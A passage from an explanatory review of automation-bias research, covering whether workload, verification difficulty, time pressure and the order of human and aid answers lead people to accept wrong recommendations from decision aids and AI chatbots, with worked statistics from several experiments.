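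People who are equally busy may also miss more with an aid than without one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared the two conditions in a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 students took part, half of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but imperfect, and students without it outperformed those who had it. The aided students made both omission and commission errors.

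*Automation*, a report that appears to describe the same comparison, attributes the omission errors to the presence of the aid, because the unaided group faced the same events on the same tasks. It also found that the aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. A modest gain on most events may not make up for a large loss on a few. For example, using invented figures, if an aid raises the chance of a correct response by 3 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 40 when it is wrong, it must be right more than 93% of the time to help overall. The experiment shows how an aid affects busy people, but because both groups had the same work to do, it doesn't show whether busier people are affected more.

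In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain both kinds of result through attention. Someone with several tasks has to decide where to look, and gives the least attention to a task that an aid seems to be handling. Because the aid is usually right, looking away usually does no harm, so the habit strengthens. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This explanation fits the gauge results well, but the doctors had no other task and still did worse when the chatbot was wrong.

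### When the case itself is hard

Automation bias also appears when people have only one task. Lyell and Coiera identified 890 papers for their systematic review and included 40, all on tasks that people could also do by hand and with aids whose output they could check. The single tasks that produced automation bias were typically diagnostic tasks in which the aid's output was hard to verify. They called this difficulty "verification complexity" and attributed the bias to the cognitive load of a decision, whatever caused the load.

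Verification complexity can grow faster than a task appears to. When prescribing software reports no dangerous interactions among a patient's drugs, a doctor verifying this by hand has to consider every pair of drugs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n drugs, so four drugs make six pairs and eight make 28. Checking a gauge, by contrast, means comparing one reading with one normal range.

The review helps explain why doctors with a single task can miss more of an aid's errors than people watching gauges. But the experiments it compares differ in many ways besides verification complexity, and few of them tested whether people made significantly more errors with the aid than without it. A stronger test would vary the difficulty within one task, as Lyell and colleagues did in a prescribing experiment.

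Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe for simulated patients whose cases were simple or complex. The software gave correct alerts in some cases, incorrect alerts in others, and none in the rest. When it failed to warn of a real prescribing error, the share of students who missed the error was 33 percentage points higher than without software in simple cases and 27 points higher in complex ones. When it raised a false alarm, 66% of students followed it in simple cases and 52% in complex ones. The researchers had predicted that incorrect software would do more harm in complex cases, but they found no sign that it did. Interrupting students during simple cases made no difference either.

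Students reported more load on the complex cases, as intended. But in cases with incorrect alerts or no alerts, students who missed a prescribing error reported less load than those who caught it. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the students who missed errors had put too little effort into the case. Catching an error could also have increased the load, because a student who finds a dangerous combination of drugs has a new problem to think about. Either way, reported load reflects both how much a case demands and how much effort a person puts in. A demanding case may make checking harder, but it may also prompt people to be more careful.

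If people also missed more in complex cases without the software, a wrong aid could have added fewer misses there. Even so, the experiment weakens the claim that mental demand alone makes people follow a bad aid. There is stronger evidence that people miss more of an aid's errors when another task draws their eyes away from where the errors appear.

Load can also make people less willing to accept an aid's advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had participants make personal finance decisions with advice from an AI system. One version advised on every decision, while the other withheld advice on some, chosen at random. Participants never learned whether they or the system had been right. Those who considered themselves expert accepted constant advice less over time, although all of it was appropriate. Withholding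 some advice limited this decline and appeared to ease the burden of weighing each recommendation against their own judgment. People who considered themselves less expert tended to accept less advice when the system withheld some.

Because the advice was always sound, the experiment can't show whether burdened people catch fewer errors. Wolczynski and colleagues also measured the burden rather than imposing it with a second task. They cite a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues in which radiologists in two of three departments found an AI tool's output so demanding to consider that they stopped using it in their judgments. Whether load leads people to ignore an aid or accept its answer probably depends on which takes less effort. A radiologist who has already formed an opinion can save effort by ignoring the aid, but someone who hasn't started on a problem can save more by accepting the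 aid's answer.

### Looking without seeing

According to the attention account, people miss errors because they don't look. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, could test this because they recorded what each person looked at. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When an alarm came on, they had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. Each reading they needed for a diagnosis stayed hidden until they clicked on its gauge, which then showed the value for ten seconds.

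Three groups of 14 students had an aid that diagnosed each fault. The aid only gave the diagnosis to the first group, also listed the necessary actions for the second, and carried out the whole repair for the third once the student approved. A fourth group worked without the aid. All the students had learned to diagnose the faults by hand and had passed a test. The researchers warned those with the aid that it was imperfect and that they should check every diagnosis.

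Students with the aid worked faster and reported less workload, and most of them checked thoroughly. They carried out 97.6% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, 93.1% when they needed three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. The last drop was greatest in the group whose aid carried out the repairs, where most students opened the right gauges but tended to skip the interventions. Students checked less as verification became harder, as Lyell and Coiera's review would predict, but the decline was small.

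After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students with the aid followed it. The three groups did not differ reliably. Of the 14 students working without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. They had the same training and extra tasks, so neither lack of knowledge nor the extra tasks alone can explain why so many of the aided students got it wrong.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every gauge needed to see that it was wrong. They opened about as many gauges as the students who caught the error but spent less time on each one. This difference in time appeared only when the aid was wrong, because students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept their usual pace. The slowing may therefore have been a result of noticing the contradiction, and nobody could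 have used the students' earlier pace to predict who would miss it.

A second experiment, with 88 students, tested whether people who checked everything had taken in what they saw. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, incorrect diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and how they related to one another. The results of both experiments follow.

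| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students using the aid | 42 | 88 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
| Followed it after an incomplete check | 7 | 6 |
| Followed it after a complete check | 11 | 5 |

Of the five students in the second experiment who had checked everything and still followed the aid, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was actually much lower. The fifth student could describe the contradictory readings but gave no clear reason for accepting the diagnosis. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four could not recall all the necessary readings.

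Manzey and colleagues conclude that people can follow a wrong aid because they don't look at the contradictory evidence, look at it without taking it in, or take it in and discount it. They compare looking without taking in to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view. Only one of the 11 students who made the error in the second experiment had clearly weighed the contradictory evidence and preferred the aid. If that pattern is general, persuading people to trust an aid less would help only if it also made them pay closer attention to what they check.

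The evidence for looking without seeing comes from very few people and depends on their memory. A student might have read the low nitrogen value correctly, accepted the diagnosis for some other reason and later misremembered the value as one that fitted it. But the errors themselves were not unusual. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports that in earlier experiments with similar methods, up to half of the people who followed a wrong diagnosis had also opened everything they needed to check it. Across the two experiments in the table, 16 of 29 errors followed a complete check. A supervisor reviewing the click records would have found nothing wrong with those 16 checks, and software that forced people to open every gauge could have prevented at most the other 13 errors.

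Students were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis if they had already seen the aid fail. In the second experiment, 2 of the 44 students who saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session followed the wrong one at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure. In the longer sessions, trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but students who had seen an early failure still checked more thoroughly than the others (97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0%). This fits the finding that people watched the gauges better when the system's reliability kept changing. Everyone had been warned before the session, but the warning was evidently less effective than seeing a failure.

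Neither experiment varied how busy the students were, so neither can show whether extra tasks make people more likely to look at a reading without taking it in. The unaided students in the first experiment were at least as busy as the aided ones, and almost all interpreted the readings correctly, which suggests that having a diagnosis on the screen changes how people read the evidence. A student without the aid has to use the nitrogen reading to choose between possible faults, while a student with the aid can open the gauge, glance at the number and approve the repair without using the reading.

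## Does time pressure make people accept more wrong recommendations?

Time pressure could make people accept more wrong recommendations because it leaves them less time to check, but no recent experiment has clearly shown that they accept a larger share of an aid's errors. In some experiments, people under time pressure did move further or more often towards the aid's answers.

Accepting a wrong recommendation can mean either finishing with the aid's wrong answer, regardless of one's initial answer, or switching to it from a correct one. Time pressure can lead more people to finish with the aid's wrong answer without leading more to switch from a correct one, because hurried people make more mistakes on their own and some of those mistakes match the aid's.

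### Faces that disappear

People find it hard to tell whether two photographs show the same stranger, which is one reason border agencies use automated facial recognition. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, gave 129 people 78 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. The faces stayed on the screen for two seconds in one block of 26 pairs, five seconds in another and ten in the third. Without a time limit, people usually take five or six seconds per pair, so only the two-second limit was clearly shorter than usual.

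After the faces disappeared, participants had unlimited time to give a first answer. They then saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, "same" or "different", and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The researchers truthfully told participants that the system was right on 92.3% of the pairs. It made two errors in each block. To make these errors plausible, the researchers used the pairs that a real system had found most borderline. The first row of the results below is calculated from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.

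| Viewing time | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answers correct | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Pairs on which people switched answers | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Share of first-answer accuracy lost when the system was wrong | 44.4% | 45.3% | 31.1% |

The system improved accuracy more after two seconds of viewing than after ten, and people also switched answers more often. But more of their first answers were wrong. Hua and colleagues point out that people who make more mistakes disagree more often with an accurate system, so they have more chances to switch. There were about 48 switches per 100 wrong first answers after two seconds, 49 after five and 46 after ten. The results don't show that time pressure made people much more willing to give way when they disagreed with the system.

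Giving way more often would have been sensible. Suppose that a person is right with probability p, the aid is right with probability a, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the probability that the aid is right is

a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p].

Based on the figures in the table, this is about 85% after ten seconds of viewing and 88% after two. Someone with no other information should have sided with the system almost every time. Participants did so only about half the time, and their final accuracy was far below the system's 92.3% in every block.

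On the pairs that the system got wrong, final answers were less accurate than first answers because people gave up correct judgments to agree with it. Hua and colleagues predicted that this loss would grow as viewing time shrank. They found no reliable difference (p = 0.29), although the proportional losses in the table trend in the predicted direction. Accuracy on these pairs did fall with shorter viewing when first and final answers were counted together. Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who got such a pair wrong had given the same answer as the system. Hurried participants therefore probably ended up with more of the system's errors, but they had made many of those errors before they saw its answer.

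The two results can both hold, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that, in cases where the aid is wrong, unhurried people first answer correctly half the time and then abandon 30% of those correct answers. They switch from right to wrong in 15% of the cases and end up wrong in 65%. If hurried people first answer only 42% of the cases correctly and abandon 36% of those answers, they also switch from right to wrong in about 15% of the cases, but they end up wrong in about 73%. A researcher who counted only these switches would find no effect of time pressure, even though the hurried people were more willing to switch and more often wrong.

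Participants seem to have switched to the system's answer mainly when they were unsure. When they called their first answer a guess, they switched on 30% of pairs where the system was right and 33% where it was wrong. When they felt definite about their first answer, they switched on 6.7% of pairs in both cases. These percentages include pairs on which the person already agreed with the system, so they are only a rough guide to how well people told good advice from bad. The faces were no longer visible, so participants could only check the system's answer against a fading memory, whereas an official at a desk can look at the passport again.

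Hua and colleagues had run an earlier experiment with easier faces. The results followed the predicted pattern but were not statistically significant, despite a large sample. The researchers suspected that participants had done too well unaided to need much help, so they chose harder faces for the second experiment. That explanation is reasonable, but the benefit of the system under time pressure has appeared reliably in only one of their two experiments.

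### Pathologists with ten seconds

Most of the face matchers, and possibly all of them, were amateurs. Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure on experts in the experiment on tumour-cell estimates described earlier, in which 28 pathology experts each judged 20 images alone and then with software. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. Participants could no longer use the interface freely once the countdown ended, so it limited both viewing and answering.

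Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the software, they were off by 11.7 without the countdown and 12.2 with it. The software improved accuracy overall, and the countdown seemed to reduce accuracy less when the experts used the software, but Rosbach and colleagues could not confirm statistically that the software offset the effect of time pressure.

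Negative consultations were equally common in both conditions. The experts gave up a correct judgment for the software's wrong one in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each time. Their reliance on the software nevertheless rose from an average of 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1:

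|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|).

I, A and F again stand for the initial estimate, the advice and the final estimate. A pathologist who starts at 40% and sees advice of 60% scores 0.25 whether she moves towards the advice to 45% or away from it to 30%. Because the variant counts any movement as reliance, experts whose estimates became less consistent under time pressure could score higher without relying more on the software.

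The researchers also modelled final estimates as a weighted mixture of the expert's first estimate and the software's. With the countdown, the weight on the software's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight on the expert's fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This is better evidence that the experts moved towards the advice, because random changes would not favour the software's figure. Hasty first estimates could still account for some of the shift, since a noisier first estimate predicts the final one less well even if the expert gives it as much thought.

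According to Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure made the errors larger but not more frequent. In the negative consultations, final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, gives reliance in these cases as 0.65 with the countdown and 0.58 without. Both comparisons rest on only 19 cases per condition, and the researchers tested neither for significance. The errors varied so much in size that the 8.4-point difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, if the cases are independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

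The equal counts of 19 are just as imprecise. On the same assumption, they are compatible with a change of about four percentage points in either direction. Time pressure could have raised the rate of negative consultations from 7% to 11%, a relative increase of more than half, without this experiment detecting it.

### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint reporting three experiments with a chatbot, has much more data on wrong advice. Participants tried to solve seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The experiments used reworded versions because many people have seen the original problems.

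The chatbot, GPT-4o, was available inside the questionnaire. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short explanation. Participants could ignore it, ask it anything, and type any answer.

In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a university laboratory, 121 of them without the chatbot. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Participants with the chatbot opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI system's answer "cognitive surrender".

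The figure of 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were mistakes people often make without it. People working alone got more than half of the problems wrong. A better measure of the harm is the drop in accuracy, from 45.8% for people working alone to 31.5% when the chatbot's advice was wrong. Participants opened the chat on only 53% of the problems with wrong advice. If they otherwise resembled the people working alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the problems where they looked at it. Participants with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77% against 65%), although half of its answers were wrong.

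The second experiment added time pressure. The 485 participants each had the chatbot for six problems and worked alone on one, which came at a random point. A countdown gave 228 of them 30 seconds per problem, and the other 257 had no time limit.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the problem without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct on problems with the chatbot | 51.9% | 38.9% |
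| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed correct advice after opening the chat | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after opening the chat | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit clearly put people under pressure, since their accuracy fell by 14 percentage points without the chatbot and 13 with it. Yet they did not consult the chatbot more often, and they followed its wrong advice at nearly the same rate. They followed its correct advice less often, which was the larger change, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit affected responses to correct and wrong advice differently (p = 0.10).

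People who used the chatbot at least twice still benefited from it under time pressure when it was right. They solved 71.3% of those problems with a time limit and 80.0% without one. When the chatbot was wrong, they solved 12.1% with the limit and 20.4% without. People who used it at most once solved 34.0% with the limit and 51.5% without. Shaw and Nave conclude that correct advice can protect people from the effects of time pressure. However, people chose how much to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

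### Rejecting a wrong answer without finding the right one

The chatbot's users became less accurate even though they did not follow more of its wrong advice. This was possible because the problems required a numerical answer, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still give a different wrong one.

Shaw and Nave combined all their experiments, including a third one on rewards and feedback, and analyzed the problems on which a person had opened the chat and received a wrong answer. With the 30-second limit, people rejected that answer and found the right one in 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points lower than without the limit. They rejected it but still got the problem wrong in 13.8% of cases, about 8 points higher than without the limit. By subtraction, they followed the chatbot in 80% of cases with the limit and about 76% without it.

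When people rejected a wrong answer from the chatbot, they found the right one about three-quarters of the time without the time limit, but less than a third of the time with it. Time pressure seems to have reduced accuracy mostly by making it harder for people to find the right answer after they had rejected the chatbot's.

Some of these failures may have been unfinished answers. Participants who wanted help had to question the chatbot, read its reply and type an answer within 30 seconds, and Shaw and Nave counted a timeout as an error. Someone who spotted the mistake but was still calculating when time ran out would score the same as someone who calculated wrongly. At work, a timeout has the same result as following the recommendation if the system carries it out unless somebody objects in time. But if the system can't act until a person decides, a timeout causes a delay rather than an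 error.

Popular accounts of the research blur the difference between following wrong advice and failing to correct it. *Cognitive Surrender*, a blog post for software developers, reports that time pressure increases surrender to the AI. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026), an Ars Technica article, reports that the timer cut correction of the faulty AI by 12 percentage points. That figure measures how often people reached the right answer, but a reader could easily think it means that people followed the wrong answer 12 points more often. In the experiment that tested time pressure, people followed wrong advice slightly less often with the timer.

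The confusion begins in the preprint, where Shaw and Nave write that time pressure increased cognitive surrender in their combined analysis, with an odds ratio of 3.19. This ratio appears to compare following the chatbot with correcting it, leaving out people who rejected its answer but still got the problem wrong. Using the percentages above, the odds of following rather than correcting rise from about 4 to 1 without the time limit to 13 to 1 with it, roughly a threefold increase. The odds of following rather than not following rise only from about 3.2 to 1 to 4 to 1. Most of the reported effect therefore comes from a drop in correct answers. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 9.88.

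People under time pressure followed wrong advice 80% of the time in the combined analysis but 72.3% of the time in the second experiment. Timeouts could explain the difference, though Shaw and Nave do not say whether they do. If a tenth of the consulted problems had ended without an answer, for example, 72.3% of all consulted problems would be about 80% of the answered ones. If timeouts are the reason, the comparison in the table understates how often people followed wrong advice when they did answer. Either way, the change in how often people followed wrong advice is smaller than the loss of correct answers.

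### Earlier experiments

Earlier studies of how hurried people use automated aids had mixed results. Rice, Keller and their co-workers found that people relied more on an aid under extreme time pressure. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) cites several of these experiments and notes that greater dependence can improve performance if the aid is more accurate than the person. Hua and colleagues describe a similar result from a medical search task. People under more pressure examined X-ray images less when they had an aid, but a highly reliable aid offset the loss of accuracy.

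Rosbach and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids: The Impact of Time Pressure* as evidence that people can rely less, rather than more, on an aid when time is short, and suggest that the effect of time pressure depends on the task.

Rieger and colleagues found no change in dependence on an aid under time pressure in their own luggage-screening experiment. They asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with either five or ten seconds per bag. Each image appeared in full for a fifth of a second. Participants then uncovered it piece by piece by moving a small window with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it they searched. For half the bags, the aid indicated in advance whether there was a threat. It was right 85% of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms.

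Participants judged 90.4% of bags correctly when they had ten seconds and 83.7% when they had five. The aid lowered their accuracy slightly, from 88.3% to 86.3%. With less time, they searched a smaller part of the bags that contained no threat and missed more threats in the bags that did. Some of these misses may have been timeouts, because participants knew that failing to answer in time would count as "no threat". The effect of the time limit on accuracy and on how much they searched did not depend reliably on whether they had the aid.

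Rieger and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference from the earlier work. Rice and Keller had used much tighter time limits, which may have left people little choice but to depend on the aid. The luggage aid was also less accurate than the participants were on their own, so they had good reason not to rely on it. The experiment provides little evidence about how often people accept an aid's errors, because the aid missed only two threats per person and the researchers compared overall performance with and without it, not responses to its correct and wrong advice.

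Differences in the quality of the aids may explain some of the disagreement. Hua's participants were right on about two-thirds of faces alone and knew that their aid was right on 92.3%, so they had much to gain from it. The luggage screeners did better alone than their aid, and the chatbot was right only half the time. In both of those experiments, people used the aid no more under pressure. If people judge an aid's value even roughly, time pressure should increase their use of an aid more if it is clearly better than they are at the task. No experiment here varied both the time limit and the aid's accuracy, so this is a guess.

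On balance, there is good evidence that time pressure can increase people's reliance on a decision aid, particularly when the aid is accurate and they can no longer examine the information well. There is no comparable evidence that time pressure makes them accept a higher proportion of the aid's wrong recommendations.

### How large an effect could these experiments have missed?

A test may show no significant difference because the sample was too small to detect one. This problem is severe for negative consultations, because there are few cases in which the aid is wrong and the person's first judgment was correct.

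Suppose that unhurried people give up 30% of their correct first answers when an aid is wrong, and that hurried people give up 40%. That is a large enough difference to matter in a hospital or at a border. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of opportunities a researcher needs in each condition is about

7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 350.

If the aid is right 92.3% of the time and people judge half of its errors correctly at first, only about one case in 26 provides such an opportunity. The researcher then needs about 9,100 cases per condition. With 26 pairs of faces per person, that means about 350 people, nearly three times as many as took part in Hua's experiment. If the aid is right 99% of the time, the researcher needs about 70,000 cases per condition. Comparing the same people with and without pressure can reduce these numbers,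 but such opportunities are still rare.

Hua and colleagues planned for enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect. But each participant saw only two system errors at each viewing time, so their accuracy on those errors could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The researchers acknowledge that they may have found no significant effect because there were so few errors, and they call for a longer experiment. They could have made the system wrong more often, but then people would have had less reason to use it, and it would have been unlike the systems now in use.

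Shaw and Nave avoided this shortage by making the chatbot wrong half the time. The second experiment must have produced roughly 750 problems on which people opened the chat and saw wrong advice. They followed that advice 2.3 percentage points less often under time pressure. By a rough calculation, this result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 4. The true range is somewhat wider because each person contributed several problems, and the calculation doesn't account for the uncertainty about timeouts. Even so, a very large rise is unlikely for this kind of problem. The experiment can't show what happens with an aid that is nearly always right, because people may have stopped checking it long before they face a deadline.

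Laboratory time limits also differ from pressure at work. The face-matching session lasted about 22 minutes, and errors had no consequences for participants outside the experiment. Each pair of faces had its own timer, so finishing one pair quickly left no extra time for the next. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown on each. Hua and colleagues suggest setting one time limit for a whole set of faces instead, and cite evidence that such a limit can be more harmful than a timer on each case.

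When one time limit covers several cases, people have to decide which ones deserve their time. An official with a queue of travellers who spends longer on one passport has less time for the others, and the obvious ones to hurry over are those the system has already approved. None of these experiments let participants divide their time between cases, so none could show whether people under pressure save time by checking the aid less.

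## Does it matter whether the person or the aid answers first?

Time pressure increased reliance on an aid in some experiments but not in others, and the order of the answers may be part of the reason. The face matchers in Hua's study answered before they saw the system's answer, whereas drivers usually see an app's route before thinking of their own. If people in a hurry tend to keep whichever answer came first, time pressure would make face matchers keep their own answers and drivers accept the app's route.

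The idea that the order matters comes from research on anchoring, in which an initial piece of information, the anchor, influences later judgments. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) describes people as starting from the anchor and adjusting away from it. Adjusting takes effort, so people who are short of time may stop too soon. Either an aid's recommendation or a person's own first answer can act as an anchor.

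The explanation predicts that time pressure has opposite effects on the aid's influence depending on whether the person or the aid answers first. Suppose that a person starts with one answer, considers another, and moves a fraction k of the way from the first to the second. If she answered first, the aid's answer gets a weight of k in her final decision. If the aid answered first and she then worked out her own answer, the aid's answer gets a weight of 1 − k. If time pressure reduces k from 0.4 to 0.2, the weight on the aid's answer falls from 0.4 to 0.2 when the person goes first, but rises from 0.6 to 0.8 when the aid does.

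Order can matter even without a deadline. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists reading X-rays agreed with an aid less often when they recorded their own reading before seeing its findings than when they saw the findings together with the image. A test of the explanation has to check whether time pressure changes the effect of order, because the effect of order alone could have other causes.

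### When the person has already answered

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied how much time participants had to work on a problem before seeing an AI system's suggestion and how much time they had to weigh the suggestion. Participants did a spatial reasoning task and a task in which they estimated a count. They always gave an initial answer before seeing the suggestion and a final answer afterwards.

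Participants generally stuck to their first responses, and they were less likely to follow the AI system when they had less time to weigh its suggestion, as the explanation predicts for people who answer first. The effect of the time they had to work on the problem depended on the task.

People could keep their first answer without being attached to it. Reading the aid's suggestion and comparing it with their own answer takes time, and they have no reason to switch until they have finished.

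Emergency clinicians also tended to keep their first answers. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 clinicians to listen to reports on 12 injured children and decide whether each needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Each report lasted about 90 seconds, and the clinicians had another 30 seconds to finish answering. They had no computer support in three cases, and in another three a screen summarised the patient's condition during the report. In the other six, the screen also recommended for or against each treatment after the report ended. Three of these 12 recommendations (two per case) were wrong. The researchers had told the clinicians that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

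Clinicians decided correctly more often with the summary and recommendations than without support (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70), and took no longer. But many did not wait for the recommendation. They gave about half of their first answers before hearing the results of the physical examination. In about a third of the decisions for which the system had a recommendation, they moved on to the next patient before it appeared.

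Some clinicians had already answered when they saw a recommendation that contradicted them. They switched in 15 of the 66 conflicts (23%) where they were wrong and the recommendation was right, and in two of the 31 (6%) where they were right and the recommendation was wrong. Overall, they kept their first answer in 80 of 97 conflicts. They may have been better at judging when to switch than the people in earlier experiments who could barely tell good advice from bad, but two switches are too few to be sure.

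Keeping their first answer gave clinicians little protection against the aid's errors, because that answer was often wrong too. The researchers had placed the wrong recommendations in borderline cases. When clinicians answered before seeing a wrong recommendation, they ended up agreeing with it in 28 of 58 cases, and in 26 of those they had already made the same mistake. When they waited for the recommendation, they ended up agreeing with it in 6 of 12 cases. The clinicians chose when to answer, so the cases in which they waited may have been harder.

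Everyone in this experiment worked under time pressure, so it can't show that the pressure made clinicians keep their first answers. They had other reasons to do so. Twelve said they had ignored the recommendations, some because they thought a system could not account for everything that matters in an emergency, and others because they did not know how its developers had trained it.

### Both orders, with and without a timer

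Fewer experiments have tested time pressure when the aid answers first. Rastogi and colleagues showed participants an AI system's prediction at the start of a task about student performance. Mastrianni and colleagues, summarising the study, say that participants with more time were more likely to move far enough away from wrong predictions. They pair this result with Cao's because in both experiments people with less time stayed closer to the first answer. But the two experiments used different participants and tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of order.

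Swaroop and colleagues tested both orders in a single task. In each puzzle, participants treated a sick alien using its own list of rules linking symptoms to medicines. Some participants saw an AI system's recommendation, with a short reason, alongside the puzzle. Others had to answer before seeing the recommendation and could then change their answer. One group had no aid. For another, each puzzle randomly came with no advice, advice at the start, or advice after a first answer.

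The system recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time. Otherwise, it was equally likely to recommend a less effective medicine or a wrong one. The researchers counted agreement with either as overreliance, even if the person would have chosen the same medicine alone.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. For about half of them, the screen showed the time left in the session and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, with 20 seconds to reconsider if the advice came after a first answer. Participants could overrun the countdown, which turned red and continued into negative numbers. The results below exclude the group with mixed advice. Scores give full credit for the best medicine and half credit for one that worked less well.

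| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with poor advice, aid first | 41% | 59% |
| Agreed with poor advice, person first | 36% | 44% |
| Time per puzzle, aid first | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Time per puzzle, person first | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Average score, aid first | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Average score, person first | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Average score, no aid | 0.66 | 0.51 |

When the aid answered first, the timer clearly increased agreement with its poor advice (p = 0.008), as the explanation predicts. When the person answered first, agreement should have fallen if the explanation were right, but it rose from 36% to 44%, which the researchers call marginal. A rough calculation from their standard errors shows that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 20, so this result is evidence against the explanation but doesn't refute it.

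A weaker version of the explanation predicts only that the timer will increase agreement more when the aid answers first. The increase was 10 percentage points larger in that order, but this difference is about 1.2 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Some of the increase in both orders may have come from people making more mistakes of their own, since the timer sharply lowered the scores of people who had no aid.

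An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues with 159 people gives the explanation less support. Participants alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. With the timer, agreement with poor advice rose from 51% to 56% when the aid went first, which was not a reliable change, and from 37% to 42% when the person did. The comparison is less clear because people who had worked against the timer kept up much the same pace after it disappeared. This suggests that people can keep using an aid in a hurried way after the time pressure ends.

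With a timer running, participants who saw the recommendation first solved puzzles 14 seconds faster than those who had to answer first, and they scored about the same. They followed the system more closely, and the time this saved on puzzles it got right partly made up for the poor advice they accepted.

### People who habitually follow the aid

Participants differed widely, which the average results don't show. Swaroop and colleagues split them into two equal groups by how often they agreed with poor advice. Those who agreed more often in the first half of the session also tended to do so in the second half, with or without a timer. They also answered faster on average.

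With a timer, order mattered most for over-reliers on hard puzzles. They scored 55% when the recommendation came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it, though answering first took longer. On easy puzzles they scored about the same either way. The other participants did about as well in both orders on hard puzzles and were faster when the recommendation came first. These figures come from the group in which the order varied from puzzle to puzzle, so the same people experienced both.

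Only about 46 people in that group had a timer, and about 23 of them were over-reliers. The analysis was also exploratory, and people who agree with poor advice are bound to score lower on the puzzles where they do so. To guard against this problem, the researchers also classified participants by the first half of the session and compared their accuracy in the second half. People who relied less on poor advice still generally did better than both the system alone and people working without it, but the over-reliers did not.

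The researchers could not predict who would over-rely on the aid. They asked about personality, enjoyment of hard thinking and performance under pressure, and found no statistically significant link with overreliance, though the questionnaires were short and may have missed a real one. The average effect of who answers first may describe few individuals well, because some people barely use the recommendation regardless of when it arrives and others accept it with little checking.

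### A chatbot at the start or at the end

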